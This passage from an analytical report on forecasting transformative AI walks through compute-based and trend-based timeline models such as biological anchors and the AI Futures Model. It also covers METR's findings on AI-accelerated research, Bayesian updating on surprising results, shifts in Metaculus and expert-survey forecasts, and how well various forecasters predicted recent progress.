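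The share of research that people still lead may be the best public sign of whether the feedback is strengthening. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate warrants caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

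The 26% can't explain a doubling by itself. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rest of any speed-up has to come from help with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff described to METR. By the same arithmetic, research could go at most twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, and ten times as fast if it did 90%. At that point, the few tasks that only people can do would matter more than all the others, and a model that learned to do them could push the feedback past the threshold even if its benchmark scores rose only slightly.

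## Why models of long-run AI progress are weak

To turn a faster pace of research into a date for transformative AI, a forecaster needs a model of how far AI still has to go and how quickly it will get there. People who hold the fourth view from the first section think no existing model is good enough, so they can accept all of METR's findings about Anthropic and still see no sound way to convert them into a number of months.

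Forecasters have mostly used two kinds of model. In one, they estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then work out when a developer could afford it. In the other, they extend a measured trend until it reaches a level that seems high enough for transformative AI, often allowing for AI speeding up its own development.

### Biological anchors

The best-known compute model is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. Its milestone was transformative AI, defined much as it is here, and its median was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Scott Alexander, a blogger who also helped to write *AI 2027*, explains how the report worked and why its date now looks too late in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

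Cotra combined three estimates:

- the training compute that transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020
- the speed at which better algorithms reduce that requirement
- the speed at which the compute available for a single training run grows

If R is the requirement, C₀ the compute of the largest run today, s the yearly factor for software and g the yearly factor for compute, then the wait in years is

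t = log(R / C₀) / log(s × g)

Nobody knew R, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Her central guesses started from the computing power of the human brain. They differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years, because longer plans take more compute to learn. Another guess was the total computation done by animal brains over evolution, which she estimated from nematodes alone because other animals added a negligible amount. She then took a weighted average of the guesses.

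These anchors, which critics found strange, had little effect on the forecast. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead.

### The parameter that moved the date

The growth rates mattered far more. Cotra, and later Tom Davidson in a successor model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox compared this with newer data from Epoch AI, which put it at 10.7-fold. By Astral Codex Ten's account, Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and chip prices. Their large error was in software progress, which they put at 30% a year and Epoch put at 200%, a tripling each year.

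The next table applies the formula to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the size Alexander gives. The figure of 2.8 for compute is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| Compute growth per year | Software progress per year | Effective compute growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (expected) | 1.3 times (expected) | 3.6 times | 22 |
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times (Cotra's main source) | 4.7 times | 18 |
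| 2.8 times | 3.0 times (Epoch) | 8.4 times | 13 |
| 3.6 times (Epoch) | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting software progress alone removes nine of the ten years. Corrections change the full models' forecasts even more. Davidson had moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding the effect of AI on research, and Crox's corrections moved it to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model. As the table shows, using the study's own rate would have shortened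 her estimate by only about four years. Most of the error came from treating an old and fairly easy image task as a guide to progress at the frontier.

The corrected date of 2030 may still be wrong. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander can compare the 2050 median only with what forecasters believe today. He counts the corrected model's agreement with current opinion in its favour. The data show that one input was too low, but the other inputs, including the requirement R, remain untested, and published estimates of software progress still range from about twofold to fiftyfold a year.

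### Whether better numbers would have been enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thought the whole method was mistaken because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money could have bought an aeroplane in 1900. Alexander replies that no such change has happened. He treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a real break in the trend, but one too small to explain an error of this size.

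Yudkowsky also argued that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another one first, so a forecast based on a single path is likely to be too late. This is sound, but it covers only surprises that speed up progress. In the comments, readers raised an investment crash and a war over Taiwan, either of which would slow it down. Someone replying there, probably Alexander, guessed that a crash would cause a delay of only a year or two, because a company such as Google could buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on.

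Other critics objected to how the model handled uncertainty. nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend heavily on one or two parameters that are little more than guesses. He thought the crucial parameter was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, and mentioned software progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for the speed of software progress and the fall in compute prices. Using a range for each would have made the forecast less confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

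Opinion may also have shaped Cotra's forecast. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if she had started with faster software progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The reply was that she had little freedom, because the Hernandez and Brown study was the only usable one at the time. But the commenter noted that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none simply raised the software parameter. So the model had room for an earlier date. Her motives can't be tested, and Alexander came to doubt the suggestion after looking into it. In any model with several guessed inputs, though, a reasonable person can reach very different dates without making an obvious mistake.

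### Scaling laws instead of brains

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the requirement without biology, which it called the Direct Approach. It starts from the scaling law in the first section. The loss above the floor, L − L₀, measures how far a model's text differs from human text for each token. The smaller this difference, the more text a perfect judge must read to tell the two apart. If K is the length of text that would pass as human, then

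K ∝ 1 / (L − L₀) ∝ C^α

The forecaster picks a length of text that seems demanding enough, such as that of a scientific paper, and calculates the compute needed to imitate text of that length perfectly. The result is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because developers may find easier ways to automate research.

This replaces a guess about brains with a measured curve, but the compute estimate is very sensitive to α. Text ten times as long requires about 5 million times the compute if α is 0.15, and 10 billion times if it is 0.10. Someone also still has to decide what length of text corresponds to transformative AI, because the scaling law doesn't specify it.

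### How the AI Futures Model works

By late 2025 the AI Futures Project thought benchmarks were a better guide to the requirement than brains. Its AI Futures Model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can do all of a company's programming. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also matches the best people in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third covers how quickly such a system improves itself.

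In the original version, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, and converted that horizon into effective compute. The model then simulates growth in chips, staff and AI assistance many times, with different parameter values in each run. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that data support only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

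The required horizon is especially hard to guess. Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. The second figure is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings. Reaching it would take an extra 3.4 years if the horizon doubles every four months, or six years if it doubles every seven.

The shape of the trend matters as much. The project's forecasters argue that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before:

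| Shortening per doubling | First four doublings | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | never |
| 5% | 14.8 months | after 6.7 years |
| 10% | 13.8 months | after 3.3 years |

The last two rows differ by one month over the first four doublings and by more than three years at the end. No benchmark measures horizons precisely enough to tell them apart that early. In the actual model, switching from the faster-than-exponential trend to an ordinary exponential moved Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Keeping the exponential but using the faster recent trend gave 2030.

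### A year of revisions

The December 2025 model replaced the one behind *AI 2027*, and the replacement itself moved the forecast by years. The milestone in the old model was a superhuman coder, slightly more demanding than an Automated Coder. With median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The five years came from these changes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
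|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments require compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The first row includes corrections to two mistakes in the old model. The model implicitly assumed that software gains never get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help researchers along the way. The forecasters say these improvements changed their views more than all the new evidence since *AI 2027* did.

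Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland then moved their own forecasts about a year or more later than the model's, partly to allow for errors they hadn't found. The evidence of 2026 went the other way, as their medians for an Automated Coder show:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

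In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons, including new models that had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the required horizon from three years to one. Cutting the required horizon shortens the forecast by about six months at the new pace. The faster doubling probably shortens it more. For example, going from one-hour tasks to a working year of 2,000 hours takes eleven doublings, or 60 months at the old pace and 44 at the new one.

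In August, Lifland and colleagues began to rely less on time horizons because they couldn't say which horizon, if any, would indicate an Automated Coder. They now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median values, and each later row changes one of them.

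| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 32 times | September 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 20 times | November 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | 20 times | about May 2030 |

The method reduces the problem of the unknown threshold, since raising the uplift needed from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by only four months. But it depends on knowing the present uplift. The values of 1.2 and 1.04 come from a METR study whose results METR considered too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may exaggerate. The forecasts based on these alternatives are two and a half years apart.

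### The surprise in November

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up. The probability of such a speed-up had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the discrepancy in both the model's parameters and its structure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

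The August update contained some possible explanations. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, noted that nobody had revised the model's figures for compute and staff since December, and that he now expected more investment. That explanation doesn't fit METR's finding very well, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Halstead also mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that could make progress in 2026 unusually fast. If that happened, part of the acceleration was a temporary catch-up, and the model's long-run forecast may need less correction than its forecast for November.

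The model may also have been less wrong than it seemed. METR thought Anthropic's overall pace could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times its earlier pace. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24 rather than 1.7, and the forecasters would have had much less reason to be surprised.

The new forecast uses the same model but discards every run that didn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for SAR in the remaining runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in runs that meet both requirements than in most runs that meet the first.

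This procedure can only select from futures the model already contains. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 passes the first filter, and those that do tend to have unusual settings. In the median one, AI already has the research taste of a typical researcher by September 2026. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, filtering would lead forecasters to wrongly attribute it to settings like these, which also produce an early SAR.

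The forecasters settled on SAR as likely at some point in 2027, rather than simply adopting the February date. Lifland's previous median for SAR had been around 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reads the same evidence more cautiously and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%.

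### What an error costs in years

The compute formula shows how much an unknown threshold matters. If a forecaster misjudges the required effective compute, the date is wrong by

log(size of the error) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The last column below uses the same formula to show how much time a sudden tenfold gain in effective compute saves.

| Yearly growth | Requirement wrong by a thousand times | Requirement wrong by a million times | Time saved by a tenfold gain |
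|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 50 times | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 7 months |

If compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold, combined growth is 50-fold a year. At that pace, even a thousandfold error in the estimated threshold shifts the forecast by less than two years. If compute stopped growing and software improved only threefold a year, the same error would shift it by more than six. Errors about the threshold therefore matter more when progress slows, so the models become less reliable when they are most useful.

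We can estimate how far an advance moves the date of transformative AI without knowing the date, because the figures in the table's last column don't depend on the threshold. The fourth view is too strong if it denies this. Two forecasters who expect transformative AI in 2030 and 2045 can agree that a tenfold gain saves a year if they agree on how fast effective compute would grow near the threshold without the gain. The growth rate near the threshold matters because that is where the time is saved. The time saved ranges from seven months to two years in the table, and it is even less certain if the gain also attracts money or speeds up research.

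To treat a surprising AI advance as evidence about timelines, a forecaster needs a model that can distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth. Suppose a million-fold gap to a milestone remains, and growth seemed to be tenfold a year. The milestone is one year closer if the surprise was a one-off tenfold jump, but about two and a half years closer if growth is actually 50-fold a year. A forecaster can't determine which is right from a single surprising AI system.

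### Why more data has not fixed the models

Six more years of data have improved the estimates of past growth, but compute rose through almost all of that time, so the data still can't show how much of the growth came from software. The AI Futures Model also assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would make timelines a little longer.

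The idea of effective compute also fits current AI development less well than it once did. It assumes that one number, training compute adjusted for better methods, determines what a model can do. That was a reasonable simplification when developers put nearly all their compute into pretraining, but they now also use compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Lifland and colleagues call the single number "increasingly fraught", although their model still depends on it.

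Time horizons have a similar problem, because a model's horizon depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about 4. The post estimates that the horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. That gap is much smaller than the one Naam found, and the post reports no sign that it is growing quickly. If horizons double every four months, models reach any given horizon nearly two years earlier on easily checked tasks than on internal company work.

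Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that METR's measurements are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed only a few people, mostly peers of its staff. Few of the tasks have penalties for mistakes, for example, and none involve other agents. This objection is serious for the threshold but weaker for the trend. If METR's human times are all too long by a factor of two, every horizon is too long by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. The growth rate is wrong only if the bias differs between short and long tasks. That could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the long tasks, as Kokotajlo thought it had.

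Forecasters also keep having to change their measures. METR's tasks become more expensive to build as they get longer, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo feared that METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027. Within a year his team had added coding uplift, revenue and research taste. Each new measure may be better than the last but has a shorter history. The staff surveys behind the uplift trend, for instance, covered seven months.

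### Looking for a cause behind the time-horizon trend

A trend is safer to extend if we know what produces it. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple mechanism for how success falls with task length. An agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work. If H is its 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/H)

and the horizon doubles whenever the failure rate per minute halves.

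If a model has a single failure rate, as Ord proposes, its 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. A single failure rate therefore doesn't describe this model well, perhaps because some short tasks need a skill that it lacks and some long ones are merely tedious. Even if the fit were good, Ord's mechanism wouldn't answer the main question of why the failure rate should keep halving every few months.

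The model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, described earlier, partly explains the growth in time horizons by tying them to compute, but compute alone doesn't seem to explain how fast they grew in 2026. The argument that horizons must eventually become infinite if AI surpasses people at everything doesn't explain what drives the growth, or whether reaching that point would take three years or thirty.

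### What explicit models are good for

The alternative to a model is usually a forecaster's intuition, which has the same gaps, but they are harder to see. Because Davidson had published his model, Crox could put Epoch's newer figures into it and see how far the date moved. The writer titotal could likewise examine the *AI 2027* models in detail, and accepts in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that Lifland's June 2025 update dealt with some of the objections, but not most. The AI Futures Project could tell how far the November outcome was from what it had expected only because it had given that outcome a probability beforehand.

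Scenarios can serve the same purpose if they are specific enough. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would take off between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. By August 2026 the team put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November it found that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That finding covers only one quantity, so it doesn't mean that everything in the scenario is happening early.

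The project's forecasters also believe that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. They point out that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted in about 2000, based on the brain's computing power, that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. But it is too early to score that prediction. Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. His revision suggests that the method can produce a wide range of dates.

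### Whether agreement between methods means much

These models are easier to defend when different methods give the same answer. In August, forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", and became slightly more confident.

The three methods were less independent than their agreement suggests. The same few people chose the uncertain values for all of them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, and that Lifland saw the result of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift values. The methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. They share one forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in that forecast would move all three dates together.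 Such an error may have shown up in November, when the team was unprepared for a speed-up of 1.7 even though the three methods had agreed.

Lifland and colleagues then produced a new set of extrapolations for SAR, which again mostly agree:

| What they extrapolated | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
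| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The gain in software research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |

Davidson's model gives that date only if AI can keep accelerating its own software progress without more chips, so the date isn't evidence that this will happen. The other rows rely heavily on what Anthropic measured or its staff reported during one unusual year. If five methods are each typically wrong by 12 months and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 5 months. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the average is typically wrong by about 11 months, which is hardly better than using one method.

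Data from another company would be a better check. The earlier rough calculation from OpenAI's figures put agents' 80% horizon on its researchers' own tasks at 16 minutes in October 2026, doubling every 19 months. At that rate, agents would take more than eleven years to reach 80% success on tasks that take a working week. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, they would take less than two and a half years. The 19-month figure is fragile, but it comes from real work at a second company and differs from the other estimates.

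## How much a capability advance should change a forecast

A forecaster who trusts none of these models still has to decide what to believe when an AI system does something surprising. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, the advance should shorten their forecast only to the extent that it was more likely if transformative AI is near than if it is far away.

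### Bayes' rule with two possible worlds

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast world, where transformative AI arrives in 2030, and a slow world, where it arrives in 2050. After any result, the odds of the fast world are

odds after = odds before × P(result in the fast world) / P(result in the slow world)

If a result has a probability of 0.8 in the fast world and 0.4 in the slow one, observing it doubles the odds of the fast world, from 1:1 to 2:1. The probability of the fast world rises to two-thirds, and the average arrival date moves from 2040 to about 2037.

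| Result | Probability in the fast world | Probability in the slow world | Fast world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier in the fast world | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Equally expected in both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Surprising in both, but more so in the slow world | 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% |
| Less progress than the fast world predicted | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |

The formula has no term for how impressive a result is. A spectacular result doesn't change the forecast if the forecaster expected it equally in both worlds, and good progress can even lengthen the predicted timeline.

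Ryan Greenblatt's reaction to GPT-5 is close to the last row. He had seen reasonably good arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon was instead doubling about every 135 days, roughly 50% faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. Someone who compared 2025 only with the past would have shortened their forecast, but anyone who had taken the very fast scenario seriously had a reason to give it less weight.

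The same evidence can therefore change two reasonable people's forecasts by different amounts. In the first half of 2022, Google's PaLM explained jokes about as well as people do, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 imitated artistic styles. On Metaculus, a website that combines and scores its users' forecasts, the median date for general AI fell from 2055 to 2040 within months. 80,000 Hours' *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?* reports that the fall was still 11 years when forecasters with better records counted for more, so inexperienced users don't explain most of it. But in the article's informal poll of people interested in AI safety, the typical forecast had moved by only two to five years, and several people hadn't changed theirs at all. Many of them already had shorter timelines than the Metaculus median, so the new systems surprised them less.

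### Evidence that may be wrong or repeated

Evidence is weaker than the table suggests when the result may be mistaken. Suppose there is a 30% chance that METR's study would have found a doubling at Anthropic regardless of the truth, and otherwise the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 as before. The finding then has a probability of 0.86 in the fast world and 0.58 in the slow one, and the probability of the fast world rises to 60% instead of 67%. Outsiders can't easily estimate what the 30% should be, because Anthropic redacted so much. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought the report was "missing too much" to be convincing.

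One finding can also support several conclusions to different degrees. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two that people tend to conflate. He treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, since AI already helps more than he had expected and is improving faster. He treats it as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A study of a company that keeps adding chips can't test that directly.

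Forecasters can easily overcount repeated successes. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several results from ten days of November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a proposed quantum theory of gravity, and proofs from both Anthropic and OpenAI that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ. If a forecaster treated five such results as independent and each as twice as likely in the fast world, the odds of the fast world would rise 32-fold, taking its probability from 50% to 97%.

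It would be a serious mistake to count each result as full, independent evidence. The results come from a few closely related models, often paired with the same proof-checking software. Once we know that such a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, we should expect other hard proofs soon afterwards in either world, so each later proof is much weaker evidence. Some of the claims are also shaky. The gravity paper is unverified and contested, and Anthropic acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statement about VP and VNP matches the original conjecture. Companies also seldom announce the problems their models failed to solve, which makes a run of announced successes more likely in both worlds.

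### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

Bayes' rule also implies that forecasters can't expect their probabilities to move in a particular direction. In the first example, before the result is known, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If it happens, the fast world goes up to 67%. If it doesn't, the fast world goes down to 25%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

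0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%

which is where the forecaster began. Someone who thinks "I'm at 50% now, but I'll probably be at 67% by next year, and I can't see what would lower it" already has the information that justifies a higher number. They should raise it today.

If a forecaster is nearly sure that a success is coming, most of its effect should already be in the forecast. Suppose success has a probability of 0.95 in the fast world and 0.85 in the slow one. Success then raises the probability of the fast world only from 50% to 53%, while failure lowers it to 25%. The forecaster will probably revise up slightly, with a small chance of a large revision down.

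The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can jump. Suppose a forecaster gives the 2030 world 45% and the 2050 world 55%, so their median is 2050. The same result, with probability 0.8 in the 2030 world and 0.4 in the 2050 world, now has a 58% chance of happening. If it happens, the probability of the 2030 world rises to 62% and the median moves from 2050 to 2030. The forecaster can therefore expect their median to move earlier without being inconsistent, even though the expected probability of the 2030 world is still 45%. Headlines that report medians can make ordinary revisions look erratic.

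Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, may be an example of predictable drift. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, by May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner, and in the autumn he said 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Several revisions in one direction don't prove an error, since new evidence can point the same way several times in a row. But if he expects to move his forecast earlier again, he should do it now. His public dates may also not be pure forecasts, because he acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments and economists to take AGI more seriously. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, lengthened its forecasts in December 2025 and has shortened them since.

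People who made major revisions after METR's report had not necessarily made a mistake earlier, though Mowshowitz argued that they must have. A forecaster who gives many outcomes a 4% chance should see about one in 25 of them happen, and some of those will justify large revisions. His better argument, in thezvi, is that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this pace in public, so METR mostly confirmed what people could have known. Whether people should have believed the companies depends on how often the companies would make such claims if they were false. If a company would announce an acceleration whether or not one was happening, its announcement is almost no evidence, and an outside study provides new information. People who had found the companies credible had much less reason to change their forecasts in November.

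### Why the Metaculus date moved later while benchmarks fell

After 2022 the Metaculus forecasts kept getting earlier for a while. According to The Decoder, the median for "weakly general AI", the easier of Metaculus's two main milestones, was at one point January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. That date passed without any system being accepted as meeting the milestone. From mid-2025 to mid-2026 the median moved later, although models were passing difficult tests faster than before.

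| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The resolution criteria are one explanation. For weakly general AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person. It must also do well on a test of what pronouns refer to and on a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Companies earn nothing by putting one system through all these tests, so a capable enough model could exist long before anyone shows that it qualifies. General AI requires a longer, adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. Better programming agents do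 little to help meet these requirements.

Strict criteria explain why the dates are later than the test scores might suggest. But the criteria were equally strict in 2025, so they can explain the change only if forecasters have become more aware of them or less confident that anyone will run the tests.

The passage of time probably explains more. In July 2025, the forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave a 25% chance of such a system by the end of that year, 50% before May 2027 and 75% before May 2030. By June 2026, roughly a third of that probability lay on dates that had already passed. Assuming no other news, removing that third and rescaling the rest moves the median to early 2029. The median Metaculus listed that June was eight or nine months earlier. So the forecasters apparently treated the year's progress as a reason to expect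 weakly general AI sooner, but the passing of another year without it had a larger effect. The calculation is rough, because it interpolates between three points and the forecasters weren't all the same people in both years.

Between June and late October, both medians moved earlier again, by nine months for weakly general AI and more than two years for general AI. Metaculus's October list puts a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI on dates before 23 September 2026, even though that date had already passed. Some users may think that an existing system qualifies and that the question will eventually resolve to an earlier date. Others may not have updated their forecasts for months. In either case, the September 2027 median shouldn't be read as the crowd's estimate of the remaining wait. These forecasts also came before METR's report and the Riemann proof, so they don't show how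 the crowd reacted to either.

### AI researchers and Shane Legg

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and their forecasts are much later than those on Metaculus. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042 in the next one. We should expect some of the gap with Metaculus, because this milestone is harder than Metaculus's general AI milestone. It covers all physical work and not just a few set tests. A change in who replied may partly explain the five-year move between surveys.

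A conditional forecast can also make AGI look closer than the forecasters expect. Suppose experts give an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, so a headline date of 2050 would be earlier than their real median.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He would accept that a system had reached it if the system passed a full set of such tasks and teams of people with complete access to it found no weak point in months of searching. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI, which includes achievements such as new scientific theories,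 three to six years after that.

He was still "comfortable" with the 50% in mid-September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. VentureBeat noted that he moved his forecast forward on 25 November, reportedly to 65%. By Bayes' rule, going from 50% to 65% takes evidence that is about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't (0.65 / 0.35). The revision is modest for a period that included METR's report and the Riemann proof, as we would expect from someone who already thought fast progress quite likely.

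### Who forecast the last eighteen months best

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen.

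| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
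| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but he still missed badly on the first two questions. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the two trends equally likely, but it guarantees a miss whichever one continues. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, that rise is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

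Almost no one predicted the progress in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The Riemann proof came in November 2026, though with a mathematician guiding Claude. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted something like it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

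Progress had outpaced forecasts before. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on three benchmarks over five years. A year later, scores were ahead of the forecasts on all three. The best score on hard high-school mathematics rose from 7% to 50%, more than the forecasters had expected in five years.

Counting these misses separately overstates the evidence, because they aren't fully independent. Nearly every question in the table is about whether AI will improve quickly, so one fact, that the faster trend continued, decided most of them. Anyone who always predicts fast progress would have scored well in this period but badly in a slow one. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of his own weren't formal predictions.

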